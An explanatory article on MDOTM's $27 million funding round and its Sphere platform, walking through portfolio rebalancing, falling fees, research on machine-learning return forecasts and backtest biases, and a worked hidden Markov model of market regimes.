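# MDOTM's $27 million funding round and its AI software for wealth managers

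## How wealth managers keep thousands of portfolios in line

MDOTM, a software company founded in London in 2015, announced on 30 June 2026 that it had raised $27 million in a round led by the software investor Expedition Growth Capital. It sells Sphere, an AI platform that banks, insurers and investment firms use to build client portfolios, adjust them as markets move and write reports explaining them.

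Asset managers and wealth managers both invest other people's money. An asset manager runs pooled or institutional money, for example through funds in which thousands of savers each own a share of one portfolio. A wealth manager, which may be a department of a bank, advises individual clients and invests for them, often in asset managers' funds. Both earn much of their income from a yearly fee, charged as a percentage of the assets they look after. The fee is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 70 basis points on $1 million is $7,000 a year. This income rises and falls with the market, but the work of looking after an account stays much the same.

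Many wealth clients sign a discretionary mandate, a contract that lets the manager choose investments without asking each time, within agreed limits. The limits might cap shares at 65% of the portfolio or rule out tobacco companies. Some advisers design each client's portfolio from scratch, but firms with many clients usually work from model portfolios, which are templates of holdings and weights that many accounts follow. A firm might have one template for cautious clients and another for adventurous ones. The weights reflect the firm's house view, its agreed opinion on markets, which might be that European shares will beat American ones over the next year or that bonds offer too little return for their risk.

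### From the committee's decision to the client's letter

Suppose a bank's investment committee decides that shares have become expensive. It lowers the weight of shares in its balanced model portfolio from 60% to 55% and raises bonds from 40% to 45%. Portfolio managers turn the new weights into exact holdings, choosing which share funds to trim and which bond funds to add. Staff then compare every account that follows the model with the new weights and work out what each must buy and sell. They check the proposed trades against each client's limits and change any that would break them. A portfolio manager or risk officer approves the trade lists, the orders go to market, and at the end of the quarter someone writes to each client to explain why the portfolio holds fewer shares.

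*AI-First Companies Win the Future* (2026), a guide for asset management executives from the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes a similar sequence of committee decision, limit checks, trade lists and sign-off. BCG says firms now adjust portfolios weekly or monthly, with staff checking limits by hand and analysts taking days or weeks to build their models in Excel.

Portfolios also go out of line when the committee changes nothing, because prices move. If a client holds 60 in shares and 40 in bonds, and shares rise 20% while bonds stay flat, shares become 72 out of a total of 112, or 64.3%. To restore the intended 60%, the manager must cut shares to 0.6 × 112 = 67.2 by selling 4.8 and putting the money into bonds. Trading to bring a portfolio back to its intended weights is called rebalancing. If the committee had meanwhile lowered its target for shares to 55%, the manager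 would have to cut them to 61.6 by selling 10.4.

One formula in a spreadsheet cell gives that answer, but 2,000 clients don't hold identical portfolios on identical terms, so copying it down 2,000 rows isn't enough. Tax is the most common complication. A client who paid 60 for the shares realises a gain of 0.8 on the sale of 4.8, while one who paid 24 years ago realises 3.2 and may prefer to wait. A client who excludes energy companies owns different shares, which may have risen by 15% rather than the template's 20%. That client would hold 69 out of 109 in shares and need to sell only 3.6. Contracts also differ. One that allows between 55% and 65% in shares requires no trade, while one with a ceiling of 62% requires a sale of at least 2.6, regardless of the tax.

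Each departure from the model portfolio can also make a client's returns drift from the model's, a gap managers measure as tracking error, so someone has to decide how much drift to accept for a tax saving. Reviewing 2,000 accounts by hand at ten minutes each takes 333 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time, and markets will have moved again before the review is finished.

It is hard to tell how much of this work firms still do in spreadsheets. Steve Twomey, the Expedition partner who joined MDOTM's board, said in the company's announcement that "the work in the middle still happens in spreadsheets", and named rebalancing, keeping portfolios aligned with house views and writing client commentary. Twomey has an investment to promote, and BCG sells advice on replacing the manual steps it describes. The UK research firm NextWealth reached a similar conclusion in an earlier survey of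 more than 50 senior executives. Professional Adviser's *NextWealth* reports that investment managers were tracking their decisions with in-house systems made of spreadsheets, Word documents and SharePoint folders.

UK managers often run portfolios on several online platforms, the services that hold clients' accounts, and each has its own systems and its own list of available funds. In IFA Magazine's *Low tech continues to drive high stakes investment, finds new NextWealth report*, NextWealth's managing director Heather Hopkins put rebalancing across these systems among the biggest challenges. If a platform doesn't offer a fund in the firm's template, the firm has to use a substitute there and maintain two versions of the template. More recent evidence concerns data more than spreadsheets. SimCorp, a software vendor, surveyed 200 investment firms for its *2026 InvestOps Report* and found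 that 63% lacked a real-time view of their data across the investment process.

### Falling fees and tailored portfolios

MDOTM argues that wealth managers can no longer afford to keep hiring people to run spreadsheets, because fees are falling while demand for personalised portfolios is growing.

Figures on asset managers' fees support this. Fages, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *An Imperative for Growth*, another BCG study, benchmarked 98 leading asset managers and found that net revenue fell from 29 basis points of assets in 2010 to 23 in 2025. Assets nearly tripled over those years, so revenue still grew by 5.1% a year, but costs grew by 5.4%. Rising markets accounted for more than 80% of gross revenue growth in 2025, which leaves managers exposed if markets fall.

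Fees have fallen more steeply for investors in US funds. *2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026) puts the average fee at 0.80% of assets in 2006, 0.34% in 2024 and 0.32% in 2025. This average weights each fund by the money in it, so it falls when funds cut fees or when investors move to cheaper funds. The simple average was still 0.92% in 2025. Large institutions are paying less too. The median quote for a $100 million investment in a pooled emerging-market equity fund fell from 69 basis points in 2021–22 to 60 in 2025–26, according to fee data from the consultancy bfinance reported in Financial Investigator's *bfinance* (2026).

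There is less evidence on whether wealth managers earn less for their own service. Evens and McCann attribute part of the fall in fund fees to fewer US advisers taking commissions out of fund charges and more charging clients directly. Clients therefore now pay advisers directly for some of what they used to pay through fund fees. BCG Expand's *Wealth Management Update 2026* (2026) puts wealth managers' revenue in 2024 at 66 to 72 basis points of client assets, with deposits and loans included. That figure covers a single year, so it doesn't show whether revenue is rising or falling.

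In the same benchmark, wealth managers with less than $20 billion of client assets took in 66 basis points and spent 58, while those with more than $100 billion took in 72 and spent 45. A fee cut of five basis points would cost the small firms more than half their profit and the large ones less than a fifth. Deloitte interviewed 35 technology and operations leaders at wealth managers around the world for *From ambition to execution*, and many cited the rising cost of serving clients and shrinking margins as reasons to spend on tools for advisers.

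Tailoring adds to that cost. The index and analytics company MSCI surveyed 250 wealth management professionals in August 2025 for its *Wealth Trends 2026* (2026), and about 98% said that new portfolios for wealthy clients include at least some customisation. Roughly half named exposure to a particular investment theme as a leading reason; others cited sectors, private assets, personal values and holdings that clients want to avoid. About 62% expected more use of direct indexing, in which a client owns the individual shares of an index instead of a fund, so the adviser can leave some out or sell losing positions to reduce tax. Respondents also complained about the operational effort, and MSCI says that managing hundreds of individualised accounts takes sophisticated rebalancing tools, which it sells.

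These professionals were describing what their clients want, but clients themselves gave a somewhat different account in McKinsey's *Five client-led shifts reshaping European wealth management* (2026), which draws on about 5,500 respondents. Besides better portfolios, they wanted advisers they could trust, service that fits their needs, and help with matters such as housing, caring for relatives and passing on wealth. A firm can offer much of this without maintaining 2,000 different sets of holdings. One Luxembourg wealth manager in Deloitte's sample has standardised on discretionary management with limited personalisation to keep running costs down. Demand for tailored portfolios is real, but firms choose how far to meet it, partly on cost. BCG estimates that asset managers have traditionally customised only for mandates of $500 million or more, and expects AI to bring the threshold below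 $10 million for publicly traded assets.

Figures on working time give a rough idea of how much time advisers could save. The typical US adviser spends 15% of working time on investment management and 22% in client meetings, according to InvestmentNews' *How does your schedule stack up against a typical advisor?* (2025). The research firm Cerulli found that advisers who outsource portfolio construction and follow the resulting models unchanged spend 10.6% of their time on investment management (*Advisors Leverage Model Portfolios to Move Upmarket*, 2025), while those who build portfolios themselves spend about a quarter (Financial Planning, *Model portfolios and other ways to devote more time to clients*). The difference is nearly six hours in a 40-hour week. Advisers can't count on saving all of that time by outsourcing, because those who outsource tend to be younger and less experienced,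 according to Cerulli, and they may serve simpler clients.

Capgemini's *Global Millionaire Population Jumps by Nearly 2 Million in 2025* (2026) reports a much larger figure, with operational tasks taking up 41% of advisers' time, but those tasks include far more than portfolio work. All of these figures describe advisers, who deal with clients. Sphere's main users are the investment teams behind them, and for those teams the time involved is still only an estimate.

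### Forecasting, constructing and writing

AI can enter this workflow in different places, and a good result in one place is weak evidence about the others.

Forecasting means estimating what markets will do, or at least recognising what condition they are in, to give the committee a basis for its view. It is the hardest job to do well, and MDOTM assigns it to a part of Sphere called AI-Driven Insights. Simonian (2025), in *AI in Asset Management*, a handbook from the CFA Institute Research Foundation, explains that examples with known correct answers are scarce in finance or soon out of date, and that familiar relationships often break down when market conditions change. Forecasters also compete with one another. BCG projects that AI could raise asset managers' Sharpe ratio, their return above cash per unit of risk, by 5% to 15%, but says in a note that the advantage will probably shrink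 as more firms adopt the tools. A US portfolio manager whom MSCI interviewed used AI to summarise text, "but for directional alpha, it's hard". Directional alpha is the extra return from calling the market's direction correctly.

Portfolio construction takes the views of a committee or a forecasting model and turns them into weights that respect each client's limits. In Sphere, Portfolio Studio does this. Machine learning has some use here. Simonian cites a 2022 study by Wu, Wang and Wu, who sorted stocks into groups with similar price trends and then set the weights by more conventional risk rules. But much of the job needs no learning from data. The sale of 4.8 in the example above and the check against a 62% ceiling are simple arithmetic, so software that automates rebalancing doesn't necessarily contain much AI. A reviewer can also see within minutes whether a proposed portfolio breaks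 a limit, while it may take years to learn whether the view behind it was any good.

Language models, the text-producing AI behind tools such as ChatGPT, do the writing. Given the holdings, trades and returns, a language model drafts the paragraph that tells a client why the share allocation went down. MDOTM's tool for this is StoryFolio. A reader with the figures can catch a false sentence, but reading 2,000 letters takes time, and a model can explain a poor decision as fluently as a sound one. Advisers have quickly adopted generative AI, the broader family of tools that produce text and other content. InvestmentNews' *Advisors lean on outsourced models as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that 68% of advisers used it, up from 49% a year earlier, mostly for productivity, client meetings, research and market summaries. Of Deloitte's 35 interviewees, 23 planned to introduce or extend AI assistants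 for advisers. Firms in Sweden and France already used them to transcribe meetings and draft the minutes, and portfolio commentary was among the tasks they planned to add next.

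## 2015 to 2021: selling AI-built investment strategies to banks

MDOTM started by choosing investments and later moved on to the rest of the workflow. In its first years it sold portfolios. Its models worked out what a bank should hold, and the bank decided how to use the recommendations.

Tommaso Migliore was 24 and taking a master's degree in finance in Milan when he and his best friend, Federico Mazzorin, built their first quantitative model. An asset manager who saw the work told Migliore he could publish it as research or make 10 to 15 million euros from it, according to *The road to a million-dollar model*, an article from his old university, Università Cattolica. The two friends founded MDOTM in 2015. *MDOTM Ltd*, a company profile from Startup.Network, says they combined backgrounds in finance and physics.

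In 2017 the company won a place on a Silicon Valley start-up programme that its publicity describes as Google's accelerator. Università Cattolica identifies the programme as the 20th edition of Blackbox Connect, run in collaboration with Google for Entrepreneurs, and says MDOTM was the only European fintech start-up to join. Being selected helped the young firm get meetings with banks, but it is not evidence that its models could forecast accurately.

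### Portfolios delivered as advice

MDOTM described its original business in a project brief for students, Università Cattolica's *Il lancio del nuovo 'Excel della finanza' con l'Intelligenza Artificiale di MDOTM*. The client specified the risk and return it wanted and any limits. MDOTM's technology built an investment strategy to fit, and the client received the resulting portfolio at regular intervals. In the example of the bank that cut shares from 60% to 55%, MDOTM would have supplied the new weights, and the bank's staff would have done the rest.

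MDOTM could also build these portfolios from other firms' products. It agreed to use the sustainable funds of Raiffeisen Capital Management, a large Austrian fund manager, in portfolios for banks and wealth managers, according to FF News' *MDOTM and Raiffeisen Capital Managment partner on Artificial Intelligence and sustainable investing*. Raiffeisen's range had eight funds with different levels of risk.

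The technology behind the advice is ALICE, short for Adaptive Learning in Complex Environments. MDOTM has published little about how it works. Born2Invest's *Fintech Company MDOTM Makes the Leap to America*, a translated interview with Migliore about the company's later software, lists historical market, macroeconomic and company data as inputs, and forecasts and portfolios as outputs. It doesn't say what kind of model produces them.

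MDOTM funded this phase by raising €2 million at the end of 2018 and €6.2 million in September 2021. The backers of the second round included Federico Ghizzoni, a former chief executive of UniCredit, Lorenzo Pagani of the bond manager PIMCO and Alberto Zaffignani of the French bank Natixis, who also joined the board, according to Financial IT's *MDOTM Closes €6.2M Series b Funding and Plans US Expansion* (2021). At the time, MDOTM had more than 30 physicists, engineers, data scientists and finance specialists, and advised on over €750 million.

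### Banca Profilo, client and shareholder

The best-documented early client is Banca Profilo, a small Milan private bank. The bank bought a minority stake in MDOTM in 2018, according to its *Relazione finanziaria annuale al 31 dicembre 2018*, so it stood to gain from MDOTM's growth when it praised the technology.

Sources differ on when the collaboration began. Financial IT's *Banca Profilo will now offer four discretionary mandates* (2020) puts the start almost three years before July 2020, which would be 2017. Banca Profilo's *Relazione finanziaria annuale al 31 dicembre 2019* dates the start to 2019 and says the collaboration led to a discretionary mandate based on machine learning. Both could be true if the firms worked together for some time before they had a product to sell.

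In July 2020 the bank added three more mandates, each with a different level of risk, under a three-year agreement. According to Banca Profilo (2020), MDOTM studied how types of investment moved relative to one another and used AI to build portfolios meant to be better diversified and quicker to adapt.

It is less clear how much the models decided. Banca Profilo's *Piano Industriale 2020-23*, a June 2020 presentation to investors, said the bank had been the first to launch a mandate managed entirely by machine-learning algorithms. A month later, the announcement of the new mandates said they combined the bank's own management skills with MDOTM's technology. If the bank's managers could change what the models proposed, clients' returns would reflect both the managers' decisions and the models' proposals.

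The investor presentation also listed a greater ability to generate performance among the "proven advantages" of AI, but gave no figure beside the claim. The July announcement mentioned a positive experience in 2019, again without numbers. Banca Profilo does not appear to have published the returns of any of the four mandates against a benchmark. Its chief executive and its head of AI strategies later wrote an article about a different product, a fund called Eurofund Profilo Equity Arbitrage. Banca Profilo's summary of that article refers to "promising results" but gives no returns and doesn't mention MDOTM.

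Italian banks did publish such figures for other mandates. Milano Finanza's *La robotica nei portafogli* (2021) collected returns on 415 of them for the first nine months of 2020. The average mandate lost 1.27%, while the average benchmark lost 2.04%. Nearly all the firms reported returns before management fees, which ran as high as 2.5%, so fees will have erased the 0.77-point lead for many clients. The choice of benchmark mattered too. One mandate that invested in robotics and AI companies gained 23.78% against a benchmark that lost 3.85%, in a year when technology shares soared. A useful record for MDOTM's mandates would need returns after fees, a benchmark with similar risk and several years of data.

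MDOTM kept selling mandates of this kind after launching its software. In February 2023 Banca Patrimoni Sella & C., another Italian private bank, introduced "GP AI-Driven", which could hold funds, exchange-traded funds and individual securities from many countries and sectors. The portfolio combined MDOTM's method with the experience of the bank's investment team, according to Financial IT's *Banca Patrimoni Sella & C. Launches a New Discretionary Mandate* (2023). MDOTM's chief operating officer, Federico Invernizzi, spoke of giving such teams "unbiased inputs". The launch announcement promised a better balance of risk and return, but there were no results to report yet.

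### How a model learns to forecast returns

Without returns from the mandates, the best available evidence is research on whether methods of this type work at all.

A forecasting model learns from a table of past examples. Each row describes one asset on one date. The inputs are facts that an investor could have known that day, such as the price relative to earnings, the past year's return, the company's debt or the rate of inflation. The target is what happened next, for example the return over the following three months. Guidolin, Panzeri and Pedio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Portfolio Decisions*, write the relationship as

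rₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + εₜ

where rₜ is the return in period t, xₜ₋₁ is the list of inputs known one period earlier, and εₜ is the part of the return that the inputs can't explain. Training means finding a function f that makes the errors small on past data.

The methods differ in the functions they can find. A linear regression gives each input a fixed weight. A decision tree sorts the examples into groups, such as cheap companies with rising profits, and predicts the average return of each group. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple calculations and can represent complicated relationships. That flexibility is useful if, for example, cheap shares do well only when interest rates are falling, but it also lets a model fit coincidences that will never recur.

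Researchers guard against this by testing the model on data it hasn't seen. Guimarães and Kimura (2025), in *Man vs Machine*, did this with Brazilian shares from March 2001 to September 2023. They used 46,312 monthly observations and 93 inputs to predict each share's three-month return minus that of the Ibovespa, Brazil's main share index. In the first round, they used 120 months for training and the next 60 for validation, comparing model settings such as the depth of a tree. They then refitted the model on both sets and tested it on later months. Every 12 months, they added the newer data to the training set and fitted the model again.

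They kept the data in chronological order because shuffling the months, a common practice in other fields, could mean training a model on data from 2020 and testing it on 2015. They also left a gap between the data sets. The target for a forecast made at the end of December runs to the end of March, so training a model on that example in January would require future data.

The usual score for such a test is the out-of-sample R²:

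R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors of a simple baseline)

The baseline is often the average past return. For individual shares, researchers often use a forecast of zero. A score of 0% means the model did as well as the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse.

Suppose three monthly returns are +4%, −2% and +1%. A baseline that always forecasts zero has squared errors of 16, 4 and 1, which add up to 21. A model that forecasts +0.1%, −0.1% and +0.1% has errors of 3.9, 1.9 and 0.9, whose squares add up to 19.63. Its R² is 1 − 19.63/21, or 6.5%. All three forecasts had the right direction, but they explained little of the movement in returns. Over long periods, even good models have a far lower R² than this.

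### What a small forecasting edge is worth

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed in 2008 that a tiny R² can still be valuable. They considered an investor who divides money between shares and cash, and who buys more shares when the forecast is higher. Compared with an investor who uses only the long-run average, this investor's expected return above cash rises by a proportion of

(R² / (1 − R²)) × ((1 + S²) / S²)

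where S is the Sharpe ratio of shares, with risk measured as the standard deviation of their return above cash. If shares beat cash by 0.5% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, then S is 0.1. With a monthly R² of 0.4%, the formula gives (0.004/0.996) × (1.01/0.01), or about 0.41. The expected return above cash therefore rises by 41%, from 0.5% to 0.70% a month, before costs.

The gain is large because S is small. Shares offer little reward for their risk in any one month, so a slight improvement in timing adds a lot in proportion. To get this gain, an investor who would normally hold 100% in shares has to trade aggressively, moving between about 37% and 164% in typical months and borrowing to go above 100%. This also adds risk, so the Sharpe ratio rises by only 19%.

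Few bank clients would accept that. A more cautious mandate might require between 55% and 65% in shares. If the manager holds 65% whenever the forecast is above average and 55% whenever it is below, the same R² of 0.4% adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to the return. If the forecasts change direction at random and trading costs 0.1% of the amount moved, trading reduces that gain by about 0.06 points. The models could add more by choosing among funds or countries inside the limits, but a cautious mandate restricts what even a good timing forecast can add.

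The 0.4% in this example is realistic for individual shares. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, found about that much and set the pattern for later studies. It used data on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016, with 94 characteristics for each stock and eight measures of the wider economy and market, and kept the last 30 years for testing. The best neural network reached a monthly R² of 0.40%. An ordinary linear regression on all the inputs scored −3.46% because it had fitted noise. A simulated strategy that bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the 10% with the lowest had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs. The monthly ratio of 0.1 in the example above equals about 0.35 a year.

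### From simulated profits to real ones

A later paper, *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023) by Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker, found that much of this profit came from stocks that are hard to trade, such as those of very small or financially distressed companies, and from periods of high volatility. Leaving these out reduced the profits considerably, and reasonable trading costs reduced them further because the strategies traded so much. The signals still made money in recent years and for investors who, like most wealth clients, buy shares but don't short them.

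Forecasts also lose value once other investors know about them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published predictors of US stock returns. Returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower between the end of the original researchers' data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical accident, and attributed the further fall to investors trading on the published research.

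The Brazilian test is more favourable and closer to what a bank could do. Guimarães and Kimura ruled out bets against shares and removed the least-traded companies, which made up close to 60% of their original observations. Their simulated portfolios earned better returns for their risk than both the average Brazilian share fund and the top quarter of funds. The extra returns had t-statistics, which divide an estimate by its margin of uncertainty, above 3 or 4. Researchers commonly treat 2 as the threshold for taking a result seriously.

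That comparison is between a simulation and funds that had to invest real money. Guimarães and Kimura used the first 180 months for training and validation, which left at most 91 months, or seven and a half years, for testing, and the models still had periods of poor forecasting. They also tried seven models, three combinations of models and several ways of building a portfolio, and picked the best forecaster by its score on the test data, so some of its lead is probably luck.

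Results from real AI-run funds are more modest. In *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?* (2022), Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found that such funds in the US didn't beat the market but did beat similar funds run by people. They attributed this advantage to lower trading costs, better choice of stocks and fewer behavioural mistakes. There were few AI-run funds to study, and their histories were short. The comparison with human-run funds is more relevant to a bank choosing between its own managers and a model, while a client who could buy a cheap index fund should care more about the comparison with the market.

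All this research concerns individual shares, whereas Banca Profilo described a method that worked with whole types of investment. A model of that kind has far less data to learn from. Twenty types of investment followed monthly for 20 years provide 4,800 observations, about a tenth of the Brazilian data set, and many of the types rise and fall together. Success with individual shares is therefore only weak evidence for a system that decides between shares and bonds.

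### Why backtests flatter

A backtest is a test of an investment rule on past data, and it can mislead even when nobody cheats. The most common cause is trying many rules and keeping the best. If someone tests 100 rules with no forecasting ability on ten years of data, the best can be expected to show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 by luck alone, more than double that of shares in the example above. A client who sees only the winning rule can't tell luck from skill. Researchers as a group have the same problem, because hundreds of them have searched the same data for patterns and journals prefer to publish successes.

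A simulation can also use information that wasn't available at the time. Its database may leave out companies that later went bankrupt, or contain profit figures that were revised months afterward. The simulation can also understate costs by assuming purchases at the last quoted price, when a large order would push the price up.

Language models have brought a new version of this problem. Text up to 2024 includes accounts of the March 2020 crash and the recovery that followed, so asking a model trained on it to trade through 2020 doesn't test its ability to predict. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu, showed that language models could recall exact values of economic and market data from their training period. Telling a model to ignore information about later events didn't solve the problem, and hiding names and dates often failed because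 the model could infer them.

The bias doesn't always help the model. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin (2023) had a language model judge news headlines with and without company names. Trading on the anonymous headlines did better, apparently because general knowledge about a company distracted the model from the news. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues tested strategies based on language models on more than 100 securities over two decades, and the advantages reported in earlier, narrower studies largely disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. This affects MDOTM less than it might because, by Migliore's account, separate analytical models make the forecasts and the language model explains them.

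Defenders of machine learning accept that many backtests are unreliable but dispute the extent of the problem. Guimarães and Kimura cite work arguing that selective reporting can't account for the very large t-statistics of some predictors, and that failures to reproduce results often come from differences in method. They also point out that a model's mistakes may differ from a human manager's, so combining the two could do better than either alone. Banca Profilo and Sella said they were doing something close to this. Guidolin and colleagues add that a model can keep updating as new data arrive, which helps when old relationships break down, though it can adapt only after some of the new data have come in.

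ALICE could also have been useful without forecasting returns. Risk is easier to predict, since turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months, and a model that measures how investments move together can improve diversification even if it can't predict which will do best. MDOTM's emphasis on correlations suggests that some of ALICE's value may have come from managing risk in this way. Comparing the mandates' losses and volatility with those of a simple mix of shares and bonds would test this.

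MDOTM and its clients should have the records for a better test than any backtest, because each portfolio sent to a bank was a dated recommendation made before anyone knew the outcome. But such a record takes a long time to become convincing. A mandate that beats its benchmark by one percentage point a year, with a tracking error of 4%, needs about 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With a lead of three points a year, it needs about seven.

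## 2022: the Sphere platform and the detection of market regimes

Through 2021, MDOTM delivered its forecasts mainly as finished portfolios. In October 2022 it launched Sphere, software that let a client's staff view and change the forecasts and build the portfolios themselves.

### From finished portfolios to software

The plan appears in the Università Cattolica student project brief that described MDOTM's advisory business. Students were to prepare the launch of the future product, which the brief called a new "Excel of finance", by studying competitors, questioning likely users and deciding which features the first version needed. MDOTM hoped that selling software would speed up its expansion abroad.

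The Excel comparison is partly apt. Sphere's users, like people who use a spreadsheet, choose their own inputs and are responsible for the result. But anyone can click on a cell in Excel and read the formula, while MDOTM does not disclose its models.

The change was gradual. In March 2022, Financial IT's *MDOTM to Become Global Leader In Ai-driven Investing in 2022* (2022) still described the company as a provider of portfolio advice. Two months later, Sella SGR, the Sella banking group's asset manager, agreed to use MDOTM's risk and return indicators in its investment process, according to Financial IT's *Sella SGR Signs Partnership with MDOTM on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Sella SGR was buying inputs for its managers' decisions, which is close to what Sphere's users get.

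Security Informed (2022) reported the launch on 17 October. According to FF News' *MDOTM Launches Sphere*, more than 15 banks, insurers, asset managers and family offices had used the platform during the previous year. This shows that institutions were interested, but the announcement gave no results from the trial to show that their portfolios improved.

A bank's investment committee could now start from MDOTM's view of markets and adjust it, or use its own, instead of receiving a finished portfolio. Users can even customise the forecasts for individual stocks, according to Born2Invest. Peter Zangari, who runs MDOTM's business in the Americas, said in AI Street's *Five Minutes with MDOTM's Peter Zangari, PhD* that the committee sets its views on sectors or countries and the software applies them to client portfolios.

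The bank was responsible to its clients for their portfolios under both arrangements, but with Sphere its staff also make choices that MDOTM used to make, such as which forecasts to override. Clients' returns may therefore reflect the staff's changes as well as the forecasts, as with Banca Profilo's mandates, so anyone judging MDOTM's forecasts has to keep the original forecasts and score them separately.

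### AI-Driven Insights

The first part of Sphere, AI-Driven Insights, describes current markets for the committee. It is built around market regimes, which are lasting market states, such as calm or turbulence, that each have typical returns and risks. The software identifies past regimes, compares present conditions with them and estimates the probabilities of low, medium and high risk one month ahead, according to the product's entry on The Wealth Mosaic, a site for buyers and sellers of wealth management technology. A written commentary explains the comparison.

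MDOTM was working on market regimes before it had a platform. In March 2022 an Italian financial innovation association, AIFIN, placed a project that used ALICE's regime forecasts for portfolio advice among its top three in investment advisory, according to Financial IT's *MDOTM’s ALICE® is in AIFIN's Financial Innovations awards 2022* (2022). The announcement says that ALICE uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to form views on risk and return, but it doesn't explain how the regime forecasts work. Regimes remain central to Sphere, which Finovate (2026) describes as software that identifies them from market and macroeconomic data.

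Macrosynergy's *Classifying market regimes* lists several methods for detecting regimes, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and Gaussian mixture models, which sort observations into overlapping bell-shaped groups. It also lists hidden Markov models, which many studies of regime-based investing use. MDOTM does not appear to have published which methods Sphere uses or how it combines them.

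Clients could test Sphere's probabilities without knowing the method. When Sphere forecasts a 20% chance of high risk, high risk should follow about one time in five. The test needs a definition of high risk that anyone can check afterwards and a long record of forecasts. Sphere has been on sale for about 50 months. Even if it had forecast 20% every month and that probability had been correct, high risk could easily have followed anywhere from 9% to 31% of the time.

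### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model assumes that the market is always in one of a few states. Nobody can observe the state directly, but each state produces a different kind of return, so returns provide clues to it. "Markov" means that the chance of being in a given state next month depends only on the state this month.

An illustrative model has two states, calm and turbulent. In the calm state, monthly returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3%. In the turbulent state, the mean is −1% and the standard deviation is 7%. The probability that the next month stays in the same state is 0.95 for a calm month and 0.85 for a turbulent one. Calm spells therefore last 20 months on average, and turbulent ones just under seven.

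Suppose that at the end of March the model puts the chance of turbulence at 10%. Before it sees April's return, it allows for the possibility that the state has changed:

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.13

The first term covers turbulence that continues and the second covers calm that ends. The chance of turbulence in April is 13%.

Shares then lose 8% in April. In the calm state this would be three standard deviations below the mean, which is very rare. In the turbulent state it is only one standard deviation below. The height of each bell curve at −8% measures how well that state explains the return, and it comes to 0.00148 for calm and 0.0346 for turbulence. Bayes' rule combines these heights with the earlier probabilities:

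(0.13 × 0.0346) / (0.13 × 0.0346 + 0.87 × 0.00148) ≈ 0.78

One bad month has raised the probability of turbulence from 13% to 78%. Other returns would have had different effects:

| April return | Probability of turbulence afterwards |
|---|---|
| −8% | 78% |
| −5% | 29% |
| −3% | 13% |
| +1% | 6% |
| +12% | 90% |

A gain of 12% is stronger evidence of turbulence than a loss of 8%, because it is even less likely in a calm month. The model in this example mostly detects large movements in either direction. A loss of 3% is not evidence either way, since it is equally likely in both states. If shares lost 3% in each of three months, investors would be down almost 9%, but the model would still put the chance of turbulence at only 17%.

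The process repeats every month. After the 8% loss, the chance of turbulence in May is 0.78 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.05, or about 67%. A gain of 2% in May would bring it down to 46%.

Nobody knows the means, deviations and probabilities in advance, so the model starts with a guess and uses it to estimate how likely each past month was to belong to each state. It then recalculates the values using those likelihoods as weights, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. The resulting states have no names, so a person or a separate rule has to label one of them "crisis".

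### What regime strategies have earned in tests

In *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation*, Allain and Kogelbauer (2026) tested a regime strategy on 36 years of US data. Their model used 12 monthly indicators, including share and bond returns, commodity prices and the extra yield investors demand from company bonds. Its four states were called expansion, inflation, crisis and fragile. To keep the meaning of each state stable, they gave the model 14 historical months as examples, such as October 2008 for crisis, and let it learn from each one only a year after the event.

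The strategy they tested in most detail held shares in expansion, commodities in inflation and US government bonds in the other two states. It divided the money according to the probability of each state, so a 70% chance of expansion meant 70% in shares. The results below cover February 1990 to April 2026 and are net of trading costs of 0.05% of the amount traded.

| Portfolio | Return per year | Largest fall from a peak |
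|---|---|---|
| Regime strategy | 9.16% | 17.1% |
| US shares | 11.07% | 51.0% |
| Equal parts shares, bonds and commodities | 7.01% | 33.2% |

The strategy avoided most of the worst losses but earned less than shares. An investment of $100 would have grown to about $2,400, against $4,500 from simply holding shares. The strategy earned more and lost less than an equal mix of the same three assets. But it could hold far more than a third in bonds, and interest rates were falling for most of the period, which pushes bond prices up. Allain and Kogelbauer also designed their four states after the crises of 2008 and 2020 and the inflation of 2022, and delaying each example by a year doesn't remove that hindsight.

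Regime models can also make a portfolio worse. In *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization*, Supriadi and Siswoyo (2026) built portfolios from Indonesian shares and bonds, gold, Chinese currency and Bitcoin. One version used all of the previous 24 months to estimate how the assets moved together, and it gained 29.97% in total from 2021 to August 2025. The other, which gave priority to months in the same regime as the present, gained only 1.60% over the same period.

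Those headline figures wrongly treat the percentage change in bond yields as the return on bonds, although bond prices fall when yields rise. Supriadi and Siswoyo repeated the test with estimated bond returns, and the gap narrowed to 7.0% a year without regimes and 3.9% with them. The regime version still did worse, largely because it had too little data. A 24-month window left only about four to eight months for each regime, from which the model had to estimate the risks of five assets and the links between them. Trading costs accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points a year. More of the shortfall came from moving into safe assets after prices had fallen, and back into risky ones after much of the recovery.

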